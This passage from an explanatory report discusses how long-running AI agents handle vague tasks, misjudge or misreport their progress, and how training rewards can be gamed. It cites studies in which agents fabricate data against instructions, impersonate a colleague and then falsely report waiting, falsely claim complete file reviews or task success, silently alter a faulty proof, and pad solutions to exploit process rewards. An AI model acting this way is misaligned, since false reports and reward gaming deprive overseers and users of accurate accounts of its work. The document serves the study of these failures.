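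The list of designs has a similar weakness. If assembly and calibration account for £120 of the £400, even a complete list with correct prices would miss nearly a third of the cost. A judge who grades the list as a piece of work will give it a high mark, but can't tell whether it brings cheaper lidar closer without knowing which costs the company hopes to cut.

If nobody is available to ask, the cost breakdown is probably the best of the three. It takes little time, commits the agent to very little, and would be useful whether the company wants to keep its sensor, replace it or sell a weaker one.

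### Ask, write criteria, build roughly, or look for a fatal flaw

Usually the agent can ask somebody. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the company wants to keep its present sensor and a 40% chance that it wants a new one, and a wrong guess would waste ten days. Going with the likelier option would then waste four days on average. If an answer takes half a day to arrive, the agent should ask, and it can work on the cost breakdown while it waits. There is no reason to ask if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does next, or if the client doesn't know either.

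Agents don't reliably ask for missing information. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They describe a request to "show churned users" that didn't define "churned". The agent counted everybody who hadn't logged in for 30 days, although the organisation had its own definition. Another agent had to look up a product detail that the website didn't have, and made up a plausible value. A third filled in a contact form with a made-up name and email address, although its instructions explicitly said not to invent personal information.

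These cases show how guessing goes wrong, but not how often it happens. The experiments varied the length of the tasks and did not count the agents' questions. An experiment like *LHAW*, which deletes a needed detail from a complete task, would measure this better because the tester knows exactly what the agent should ask about.

Asking can also fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. An agent that asks should therefore check that the question reached the right person, and decide what to do if no answer comes.

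When a client can't say what it wants in the abstract, the agent can write its own success criteria and show them to the client. The client can easily correct a criterion such as "The same range, for under £250 a unit, using parts we can buy today". The two agents in the Anthropic experiment did the same thing without a client when they agreed on what "done" meant before each stage. The risk is that the agent then treats its criteria as the goal, though they were a guess. Simon's example was a chess program that can't calculate to the end of a game. It picks the move that scores highest on some formula, and that move can be far from a winning one.

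Another way to start is to build a rough version of the whole thing. For lidar this could be a one-page estimate of the cost and performance of a complete sensor, with crude figures for every part. A rough version is mainly useful for showing connections between parts that separate studies would miss. For example, a cheaper laser may give a weaker beam, which may need a more expensive detector. A rough version also gives the client something to criticize, which people often find easier than describing what they want.

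The agent can also look for the cheapest test that could show that its approach is wrong. Suppose it wants to replace the sensor's moving mirror with a chip that steers the beam. The idea works only if a supplier sells the chip at the right price and the chip survives the heat and vibration in a car. A day of enquiries will settle the price, which has a 30% chance of ruling the idea out. The durability test takes 20 days and has a 50% chance of doing so. If the agent stops at the first failure, the two orders have these expected costs:

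- price first: 1 + 0.7 × 20 = 15 days;
- durability first: 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 20.5 days.

Checking the price first is better, although the durability test is more likely to end the project. If the results are independent, the agent minimizes the expected cost by running the tests in order of their chance of failure divided by their cost, highest first.

None of these options is best for every vague task. A question helps most when the client knows the answer, and a rough version helps most when the client will recognise what they want on seeing it. A quick test helps when the goal is clear enough but it's unclear how to reach it, though the test can't show that the client wanted something else.

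### Where early assumptions lead

The best evidence that the first steps matter comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task, so a reasonable guess that turned out badly didn't count.

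AI models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use runs by type, and separated new mistakes from consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, were the most common, but only 35% of them were new, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes and 75% of mistakes about tools and surroundings, such as assuming that a program is installed when it isn't. Rahman and colleagues conclude that runs start to go wrong with false beliefs and faulty assumptions, which lead to most of the bad commands a reader notices in the log.

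After their first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. Some of that gap may come from hard stretches of a task, which would produce several mistakes in a row even if none caused the next. Two AI judges agreed only moderately on which mistakes were fresh, so that classification is less certain than the marking of steps as wrong. About 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

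Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the fault behind the failure typically entered early, 18% of the way through the run. A further 67% of the run typically passed before the fault showed. In 13 runs the fault entered while the system was still settling the goal, the permissions and the budget, and in another 24 it entered while the system was choosing a plan or an action.

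Agents in these runs often had the means to correct the fault. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. However, an AI model did the annotating, and in 37 of the 88 runs where its choices could be compared with human labels, it placed the origin before the step that people had called decisive. Part of that difference arises because the people were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run, rather than the fault's origin. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover from equally early faults.

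*UltraHorizon* (2025) describes a similar pattern in older models on long exploration tasks. Agents settled into their first assumptions and habits, and kept trying small variations of familiar actions. The paper distinguishes this from a lack of ability, such as weak memory or poor tool use.

Vagueness isn't the only cause of bad first steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found early short-sighted choices even in fully structured settings where every action had a predictable result. Agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while those that looked ahead and compared whole sequences of actions recovered much more often, no matter when the first error occurred. Looking ahead is harder to apply to the lidar task, because the agent needs a way to judge which sequence ends better.

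### When an intermediate product is evidence of progress

An agent on a vague task can still produce a lot, such as plans, tables, drafts and code. An intermediate product is good evidence of progress if someone can check it before the work is finished, it would look different if the approach were failing, and later work can build on it.

The comparison with a failing approach can be put in numbers. If an approach has a chance P of working before a product appears, the odds afterwards are

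odds after = P/(1 − P) × (chance of this product if the approach works) / (chance of this product if it doesn't)

Suppose the design for the beam-steering chip has a 50% chance of being sound. A capable agent will write a polished report 95% of the time if the design is sound and 90% of the time if it isn't, so a polished report raises that chance to only 51%. If a sound design passes a bench test 90% of the time and an unsound one passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance from 50% to 82% and a failure lowers it to 11%.

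A plan is usually weak evidence of progress, because a plan for a hopeless approach can look as orderly as a plan for a good one. It is more useful if it states what the agent expects to see at each stage, since unexpected results can then count against it. An unchecked plan is risky because later work depends on it.

A polished draft is even easier to overrate. Language models write fluent prose easily, and most of what a reader notices first, such as clear structure and a confident summary, can be present even when the findings are wrong. A draft is worth more once somebody can trace its figures to files and its references to real publications.

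A failed experiment, though it looks like a setback, may be the most informative thing an agent produces all week, as the failed coating was for the sensor team. But the record has to include the set-up as well as the result, because if the agent wired the chip wrongly, the failure is not evidence about beam steering.

A passing test is good evidence only if a bad product would have failed it. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet went on to solve the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages revealed mistakes they had missed. Agents operating computers usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The tasks in the two groups differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. A test that an agent writes for its own code can also contain the same misunderstanding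 as the code.

A mistake in an intermediate product can also spread to the later work that relies on it. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a case in which an early table in a data analysis left out a filter for deleted records. All the later analyses used the table, so all their results were too high. The results agreed with one another, but that was no sign that they were right. Developers who want to train models with process rewards, which are given for intermediate steps, face the same problem of telling a sound step from one that only looks sound.

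### A long research run with few hypotheses

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) followed the products of one long, open-ended task from beginning to end. Transect is a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute and its partner Meridian Labs. It places everything an agent did on a single timeline and uses AI models to label each piece of the work.

The run came from a test that gives an agent a research brief based on a finished but unpublished paper by human scientists. The brief asked for a way to detect, without knowing the right answers, when changes in incoming data are making a prediction model less accurate. The method had to beat several standard detectors and survive a test, fixed in advance, that could prove it wrong. The agent also had to write a paper that it judged good enough to be accepted at a machine-learning conference. A human operator could help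 with technical obstacles but didn't direct the research.

A Claude Opus 4.7 agent led the work and launched 79 helper agents. Together they generated about 13 million tokens. The labelling model classified each of the lead agent's 580 outputs by its main activity. It labelled 56 as reflecting, 27 as interpreting evidence, and only two as forming hypotheses. In those two outputs, the lead agent was planning to derive theoretical results for a detector it had already proposed, and it passed the work to a helper.

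The token counts show a similar imbalance. Self-review took 7.8 million tokens and writing the paper took 2.9 million, together about three quarters of the total that the tool attributed to new work. Thinking up solutions took about 22,000, or less than 0.2%. Most of the shared files that agents opened were in the paper's folder, and they opened the draft of the experiments section repeatedly. The agent ran experiments and went through cycles of building and testing, but Pilditch and colleagues found no equally strong cycle, earlier in the run, of generating several ideas and choosing between them.

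The brief was vague about the new method but clear about the paper, which has a familiar shape and can always be improved. An agent that looks for differences to reduce will find plenty in a draft. This would explain the pattern, but the run doesn't establish it. Pilditch and colleagues also suggest that the software around the model may have been poorly suited to scientific work, or that some of the reasoning may not have been recorded.

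The labels may be inaccurate. Each output got only one label, so an idea that came up during debugging could have been labelled only as "debugging". The labelling model gave the same answer all five times for 82% of the outputs, but it could have been consistently wrong. The data also come from a single run. Even if the true number of hypothesis-forming outputs were ten times higher, they would make up only 3% of the lead agent's outputs.

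The references are a more direct check on the finished paper. Pilditch and colleagues verified 20 of the agent's 46 cited works in public registries and found matching titles for another eight. That left 18 unconfirmed, compared with four of the 69 in the human scientists' paper. A missing entry doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but more than a third of the agent's citations were still in doubt after millions of tokens of self-review.

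Pilditch and colleagues propose changing this pattern by requiring the agent to compare several candidate methods before it starts drafting. For the lidar task, the company could ask for three ways to cut the cost, each with the test that could rule it out with the least effort, before it accepts any report.

### Carrying the work from one session to the next

On a task that lasts for days, the intermediate products also have to serve as the agent's memory. Besides a progress file like the one in Mishra-Sharma's cosmology project, programmers use a version history, which records each saved change to the files with a short description. An agent starting a new session can read what changed and when, and restore an earlier version if something has broken.

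Anthropic's 2025 guidance on harnesses for long-running agents adds a feature list. In the first session, the agent expands the client's short request into specific features, writes steps for testing each one, and marks them all as failing. The list for a copy of a chat website had more than 200 entries. In every later session, the agent reads the progress file and the version history, checks that the program still runs, and picks one unfinished feature. It may mark a feature as passing after testing it, but it may not delete or rewrite the tests. Anthropic introduced the list because agents had tried to build everything at once and, in later sessions, would see the existing work and declare the project finished.

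The list also protects against forgetting a requirement once the design has met it, a danger Simon saw in the architect's way of working. He contrasted the architect with the British navy, where some fourteen departments took part in designing a battleship and each represented its own requirements, so the others couldn't easily forget them. A feature list gives a single agent some of that protection if the agent retests old features after making changes.

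A version history helps less when the original idea was wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning the agents to a saved state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

For a vague task, the files should therefore record assumptions as well as features. The lidar agent could write: "We assume the company wants to keep the 250-metre range, but we haven't confirmed this. The choice of laser depends on it." If an agent in a later session learns that the assumption is wrong, it can then find the work it has to redo. The agent should also be careful about which features it marks as passing. It can mark "parts cost under £250" as passing or failing once the quotes arrive. But "carmakers will accept the new sensor" may stay open for a year, and an agent that marks it as passing before then is only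 giving its opinion. Unless somebody outside the run checks the marks, the list is only the agent's own report of its progress.

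## How accurately do AI models report their own progress?

Researchers can check an agent's account of its work when they have a separate record of that work, such as a database, a simulator or a log of every file the agent opened. Several groups published such comparisons in 2026. The agents' reports were often wrong, though the kind of mistake depended on the model, the task and when the report was due.

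Suppose an agent has to move 300 customer records to a new database. It can misreport its progress in four ways:

- Wrong stage: it has moved 100 records and reports that it hasn't started.
- Missing report: its instructions require an update after every batch, and it sends none.
- False completion: it has moved 290 records and reports that it has moved them all.
- Missed completion: it has moved all 300, but keeps working or reports that the job is unfinished.

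A supervisor who expects a report and gets none at least knows that something is missing. When an agent wrongly reports that it has finished, the supervisor gets no such warning, and the run usually ends. An agent that doesn't recognize it has finished wastes time and may break the work by continuing to change it.

### Progress labels in customer support

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues measured agents' progress reports throughout a task. They used an existing test in which an agent helps a simulated customer of a phone company. They required the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels for the stage of the job: still gathering information, ready to act but nothing changed yet, something changed but not finished, or nothing left to do.

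A program determined the true stage by replaying the conversation up to a given message in a fresh copy of the simulated company and reading the resulting state. If nothing had changed, the agent hadn't acted yet. If something had changed but the test's conditions for success weren't met, the agent was mid-task. If they were met, the task was complete. The program determined the stage before it looked at the agent's label. An unchanged state can't show whether the agent is still asking questions or is ready to act, so the program accepted either label in that case.

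Eleven models attempted all 114 telecom tasks. Four of them left the label off at about 90% or more of the points where it was due. The other seven almost always included it, and this table gives the share of their labels that were correct:

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
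| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The models that did worst mid-task mostly understated their progress. In between 82% and 90% of their wrong mid-task labels, they reported a stage before the first action, and in the rest they reported that the task was complete. GPT-5.5's accuracy also fell from 22% in the first fifth of the mid-task stretch to 7% in the last. Runs in which every mid-task label was wrong were most common when the phone had several faults. The models may have been labelling the next repair instead of the whole job.

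GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake, and every label it got wrong named too early a stage. It labelled all 726 mid-task messages correctly, but only 65 of the 135 after completion. In 42 of those 135 cases, the customer hadn't yet written anything like "fixed" or "thanks". In another 18, the agent had completed the job by transferring the customer to a human colleague. Astra didn't report completion in any of these 60 cases, but it did in 65 of the other 75. Waiting for the customer to confirm that the phone works is arguably good practice, so part of this error may come from how the researchers defined completion.

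Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern on the 106 usable tasks. It was correct 94.7% of the time mid-task but 63.6% of the time after completion. In a scripted test from the same paper, however, it labelled finished tasks correctly 98.8% of the time, so how often it fails to recognize that a task is finished depends heavily on the setting.

Astra's scores also depend on how the researchers handled formatting. The original program expected only a label, but Astra put every reply inside JSON, a format for structured data, and the program rejected all 1,091 of its labels. The table shows the scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol after the researchers removed this wrapper. With it removed, Astra was the most accurate model mid-task.

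Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so GPT-5.5's figures come from answers it gave without reasoning first. But reasoning doesn't guarantee accuracy. Grok 4.6, whose reasoning can't be switched off, was still wrong at nearly half of the mid-task points.

Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers ask. In a 2024 study by Bishop and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, agents operating apps had to estimate their progress at every step. Human annotators judged 87.4% of the progress estimates and 97.3% of the completion estimates correct. The study covered only 40 tasks, and its agents reported to their own planner rather than to a customer.

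### When no report arrives

Researchers can't choose when an agent should report its progress in an unscripted conversation. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. In a typical scenario, a user wants to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. After moving the meeting, the agent should tell the user what comes next and add the label for unfinished work.

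Each script stops at five points for the model to write the next turn. At four of these points it should send a labelled report, and at the fifth it should use a tool without reporting. All the earlier turns are fixed text, so a mistake at one point can't affect the next. A program works out the correct label before the model answers.

Six of the seven models in the main experiment reported their progress correctly less often before the end of a task than at the end, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, had the widest gap. It reported correctly 97.9% of the time when the task was finished and 2.9% of the time after the first of two steps. GPT-5.5 had no clear gap, but it was right only 34% to 58% of the time at every point.

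Most of these failures were missing reports. In a follow-up batch, the researchers looked at the two points where the agent could take another action instead of speaking. In 48.1% of responses, the models used a tool when they should have reported, and in 25.4% they replied without a label. Another 10.7% had a label in the wrong format, 11.4% were fully correct, and the remaining 4% or so had a well-formed but wrong label. Missing reports, the first two groups, made up about 83% of the failures, whereas wrong labels had dominated in the telecom test.

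StageIF's low scores therefore show that a supervisor who relies on regular updates often won't get them, but they are weak evidence of whether models know what stage they are at. The demand for a label only partly explains the missing updates, because two of nine models skipped the expected reply about half the time even when not asked for labels.

The researchers tried several remedies. Telling the models the true stage should have fixed any failure caused by misjudging it, but in the six models with a clear gap, this closed at most a sixth of the gap, even at the favourable end of the confidence intervals. A reminder just before the reply reduced the share of replies without a label from 25.4% to 16.6%, but the models still used a tool instead of reporting about half the time. Switching on reasoning in four models changed their accuracy before the end of the task by −12.5 to +7.5 points,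 compared with gaps of 52 to 88 points.

Asking a separate question about the stage may not work as much better as the models' score suggests. They answered 98% of 2,654 such questions correctly, but the right answer was always that the agent still needed information, so a model that always gave this answer would have scored 100%. When the researchers repeated the question to six models that had reported completion with a step still left, the models repeated the false report in all 820 cases.

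The models included a marker correctly 99% of the time under a simple rule that required one only in the final reply. When the researchers removed the tool for the remaining step and added a note that another system would handle it, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some models may have understood "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves.

A harness that depends on an agent's reports can fail when they are missing. Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that 13 use a signal from the model to decide when to stop. In their simulation on 12 two-step tasks, a harness that required the label ended 22.7% of runs because the label was missing and 1.6% because the agent falsely reported completion. Agents completed 40.8% of the tasks under this rule, compared with 53.8% when the harness handed control back to the user whenever the agent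 didn't call a tool. The two versions also gave the agents different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

### Claims of a complete review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on false completion. It measures overclaims, which are reports of work or completion that the agent's own record contradicts. For example, an agent overclaims if it says it read a file it never opened, even if the rest of its work is excellent.

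The OverclaimBench test has five jobs. In each one, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Three collections contain software or its configuration, one contains mathematical proofs, and one a software team's backlog. The collections range from 100 to 519 files, and each would fit in the context window of any of the proprietary models. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review and put no pressure on them to hide anything.

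The rule for whether an agent had looked at a file was lenient. A file counted as touched if the output of any of the agent's tools, even a keyword search, included one line that appeared in no other file. Lines read by a subagent, a helper that the main agent launches, also counted. Seeing only the file's name did not. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

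Each collection also contained one to four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success while it is failing. The researchers had recorded every line a reader would need to find each defect, so they could check whether any unread lines were important.

Twelve models made 1,140 runs in total. In 774 of them, or 67.9%, the agent left at least one file untouched.

| Type of run | Number of runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
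|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | | 32.4% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a complete review or doesn't disclose that the review was incomplete. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Omission counted as a failure because the prompt had asked about scope. An agent that skipped every unpromising file could still have written an honest brief by saying so.

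The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. All of Opus 5's misleading reports contained an explicit false claim. Grok 4.6 usually just didn't mention the unfinished work, with 54 such reports and eight that made false claims. Claude Fable 5 touched every file in 47% of its runs, more often than any other model, but its reports were misleading for 40 of its 53 incomplete runs.

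Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Incomplete reading explains much of the difference, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but they let the client know that the remaining files needed checking, which a false claim of completeness hides.

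These rates don't describe ordinary office work. The researchers developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and chose large, interconnected collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each incomplete report was misleading, and it gave the same verdict in all eight attempts for 91% of the reports. Chance variation is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the model could still have been consistently too strict or too lenient.

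### The effect of subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested whether splitting the files among subagents avoids gaps, using six Claude and GPT models on the same five jobs. In 600 runs they told the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and in another 600 they told it to do everything itself.

Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. It also cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195.

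Delegation left fewer reviews incomplete, and misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. Among the incomplete reviews, however, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This increase may reflect smaller gaps that were easier to overlook, rather than less honesty. Even so, a client using delegation should be less inclined to trust an agent's silence about a gap.

A lead agent that relies on helpers may also repeat claims it never checked. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card, the report it published with Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

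### Stopping too early or too late

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the 90-minute limit cut off 79% of the unresolved runs while the agent was still working. In 124 runs, the agent stopped on its own before the work met the success criterion. The paper classes 14 of these as false finishes because the agent had earned at least 0.75 of the available credit and still had time left. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, stopped with 0.92 of the credit on a database task.

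Seven of the 14 came from a single legal task, where seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Since so many models stopped at nearly the same point, the most likely cause is something in the task, such as a hidden check that none of them anticipated. The result is still useful, because real clients also have requirements that an agent doesn't anticipate, but it is weak evidence of how often agents stop too early on other tasks.

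Stopping at a lower score is harder to interpret. Kimi K2.6's average score was just 0.11 when it stopped early. It might have believed the work was done, or it might have given up. The score doesn't show which, so a tester also needs to read the agent's last message.

A model can end a run by accident when it honestly reports that it is still working, because many harnesses treat a reply without a tool call as the end of the task. In OverclaimBench, five runs by the model Qwen3.8-27B produced no review and ended with a message that work was still under way. When Smyth and colleagues repeated those runs, each produced a complete review.

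Robot tasks allow a more direct test, because the agent can state whether it succeeded. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or handing them from one arm to the other. At the end of each task, the agent was supposed to report success or failure, and a hidden program checked the result.

GPT-6 Astra falsely reported success in three of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 with the test's own harness and in 11 of 41 with Claude Code. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or tool calls before the agent could report, Opus 5 falsely claimed success in about 48% of its failures with each harness, compared with 18% for Astra. Across these three set-ups, agents reported failure after only two of 126 successful attempts.

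A false report about the robot is less clearly the agent's fault than a false claim to have read a file. The robot agent had to judge from camera images and contact sensors whether a block was in place, so it could have made an honest mistake. The reviewing agent already had the record of the files it had opened.

In another simulated test, older and smaller models were much more likely to miss that they had completed a task. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 household episodes in which the agent saw only a camera view and got no signal that an action had worked. They scored whether the agent completed the task, and whether it both completed the task and ended with a correct report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed 40.4% of the tasks and correctly reported nearly all of those, for a combined score of 37.1%. InternVL3.5-38B completed 39.9%, but its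 combined score was only 17.4%. It often continued past the goal until it ran out of steps. The combined score alone would make InternVL3.5-38B look much worse at household tasks than it is.

### Figures from the companies

AI companies have begun to measure false claims of completion themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

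The clearest figure is for summaries of recent code changes. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This large improvement doesn't extend to every kind of report. In OverclaimBench, which involves reviewing several hundred files, 40% of all Fable 5's runs ended with a misleading account of which files it had covered. The tasks differ, and the two tests may also define dishonesty differently.

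Other honesty figures in system cards don't measure how accurately models report their progress. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. An agent that overclaims in a file review has no such instruction. Comparing figures across cards is also risky because the tests change. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests within weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra and added the model's results on the new versions to the card.

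Tests before release also don't show how often false reports reach users. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misalignment episodes. That percentage is of episodes, and most sessions may have had none.

### What the tests leave out

All of these tests are easier than a long task with an unclear criterion. They last minutes or hours, and a program can check whether a file has been touched, a meeting has been moved or a block is in place. In OverclaimBench, the agent could have checked its own progress by comparing a list of the files with a list of those it had opened. An agent trying to make car lidar cheaper has no list of all the useful designs, so neither it nor a tester can say what share of them it has examined.

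These results therefore don't establish an error rate for vague tasks. The rate could well be higher, since the agent has less to check its report against. Agents might also hedge more when the goal is vague, but these tests can't show whether they do.

The tests also cover only what an agent has done so far, not how likely it is to succeed. The *EmbodiedMonitor* study did ask for forecasts, and the early ones were too optimistic. An agent could label every stage correctly and still badly misjudge whether it will finish.

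In one case from OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof containing a mistake and asked whether the proof was ready to approve. In some of its reports, the model approved the proof and described the faulty step in a corrected form, without mentioning the change. It also claimed in these reports that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Counting the files it touched would not have revealed the problem, because the model had the whole file.

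## What makes AI models misjudge their own progress?

Missing information can't explain every false progress report. For example, an agent that falsely claims to have reviewed every file could have checked that claim against its own log. Some proposed explanations concern training, where developers may reward the wrong thing. Others concern the run, where an agent's earlier mistakes and records affect what it does next.

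### One score for a thousand steps

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward arrives only at the end. If an agent takes 1,000 steps, makes 30 mistakes and still succeeds, the simplest methods make all 1,000 steps more likely, including the mistakes. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called the credit-assignment problem.

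Averaging over many attempts helps, but slowly. Suppose an extra check at one point raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, and the agent makes the check in half of its attempts. A trainer then needs about 100 full attempts before the difference reaches two standard errors. If the check raises the chance only from 49% to 51%, the trainer needs about 10,000.

Accurate progress reporting is even harder to learn from outcomes, because a report often has no effect on the result. An agent that finishes at step 1,000 earns the same reward whether it wrote "nearly done" or "about a third done" at step 300.

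However, scores for whole runs can reveal a lot about single steps. If an attempt with steps A and B earns 5 points, one with A and C earns 4, and one with B and C earns 3, then A is worth 3 points, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analysed a method that does this on a large scale by choosing the step rewards whose totals best match the recorded scores. They proved that, with high probability, the method's error in predicting how well a given way of acting will score is at most a constant times

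H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of recorded runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how poorly the recorded runs cover the situations and actions that matter. It is large if the new way of acting often leads to situations or actions that are rare in those runs.

Because C concerns single steps, the records need enough examples of each choice in each situation, but they don't need to include every possible run. Twenty yes-or-no choices, for example, allow about a million different runs. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from a factor that grows as a power of H. With everything else fixed, the number of runs in their guarantee grows with the cube of H, so it is a million times larger for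 a 1,000-step task than for a ten-step task. This is an upper bound, and real training may need far fewer runs.

The proof also assumes that the true step rewards are among the candidates and that the recorded scores are right. An agent that invents a new way to make lidar cheaper will soon reach situations that no recorded run covers, and somebody still has to judge the result. The theorem therefore weakens the claim that outcome rewards are inherently too crude, but it doesn't show that developers have enough long runs to learn from, and they may well not. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay based largely on its author's experience at METR, suggests that models probably train on many more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and use less computing power.

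### Rewarding the steps

Developers can use process rewards instead. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of mathematical solutions, then trained a verifier to predict those judgements. It performed about 8% better than verifiers trained only on final answers, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so other groups automated it. They had a model complete each partial solution many times and used the share of correct answers as the score for the latest step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, note that training on such scores had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. They argued that a poor step can get a high score just because the steps before it were good. They proposed rewarding the change instead:

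progress = chance of a correct answer after the step − chance before it

In one of their examples, a step lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, and another step, taken from a worse position, raises it by 20. Ranking the steps by the chance of success after each one keeps the first and discards the second.

Setlur and colleagues call whoever continues the work the prover. A cryptographer who could certainly read the museum's diary from the raw photographs would be a poor prover, because thirty hours of cleaning and typing would count as no progress. A novice who was certain to fail would be equally uninformative. Using the model in training as its own prover adds nothing, since standard methods already estimate from outcomes how much each step changes the model's chance of success. Useful provers succeed more often after the model's good steps than after its bad ones, and some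 are weaker than the model. On mathematics problems, this approach needed only a fifth to a sixth as many training samples as training with outcome rewards, and it raised accuracy by more than 6%.

If the estimated chances of success are exact, the progress scores along a solution add up to its final score, 1 or 0, minus the prover's chance of success at the start. A model therefore can't raise the total by adding steps that only look productive. But estimating these chances requires checking each completed attempt against a known answer, which vague tasks don't have.

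### How a model can earn bonuses without making progress

Many process rewards come from a model that reads a step and judges whether it is correct or useful. Adding up these scores can reward the wrong behaviour, as a training example from Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, shows. The model thought about a problem for three steps, then worked for six more and got the wrong answer. Its scores were

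0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32

The total is 2.54, even though the answer is wrong. Stopping after the three thinking steps would have earned 2.71. Under this scheme, models learned to write out their thinking without solving the problem.

The paper's remedy is to value a solution by its worst step. In the example, this makes every step less likely, especially the first wrong one. Also adding a small share of rewards based on known answers gave the best results. But the answer checker accepted some long, repetitive solutions as correct, and training on them made the model collapse within five updates.

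Averaging the step scores creates a different loophole. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward in which the final verdict counts for 60% and the share of steps judged correct counts for 40%. A solution with three right steps and one wrong one earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30 for its steps. If the model splits each right step into ten trivial ones, it earns 0.4 × 30/31 = 0.39 despite making the same mistake. Models in the experiments learned to pad their solutions this way.

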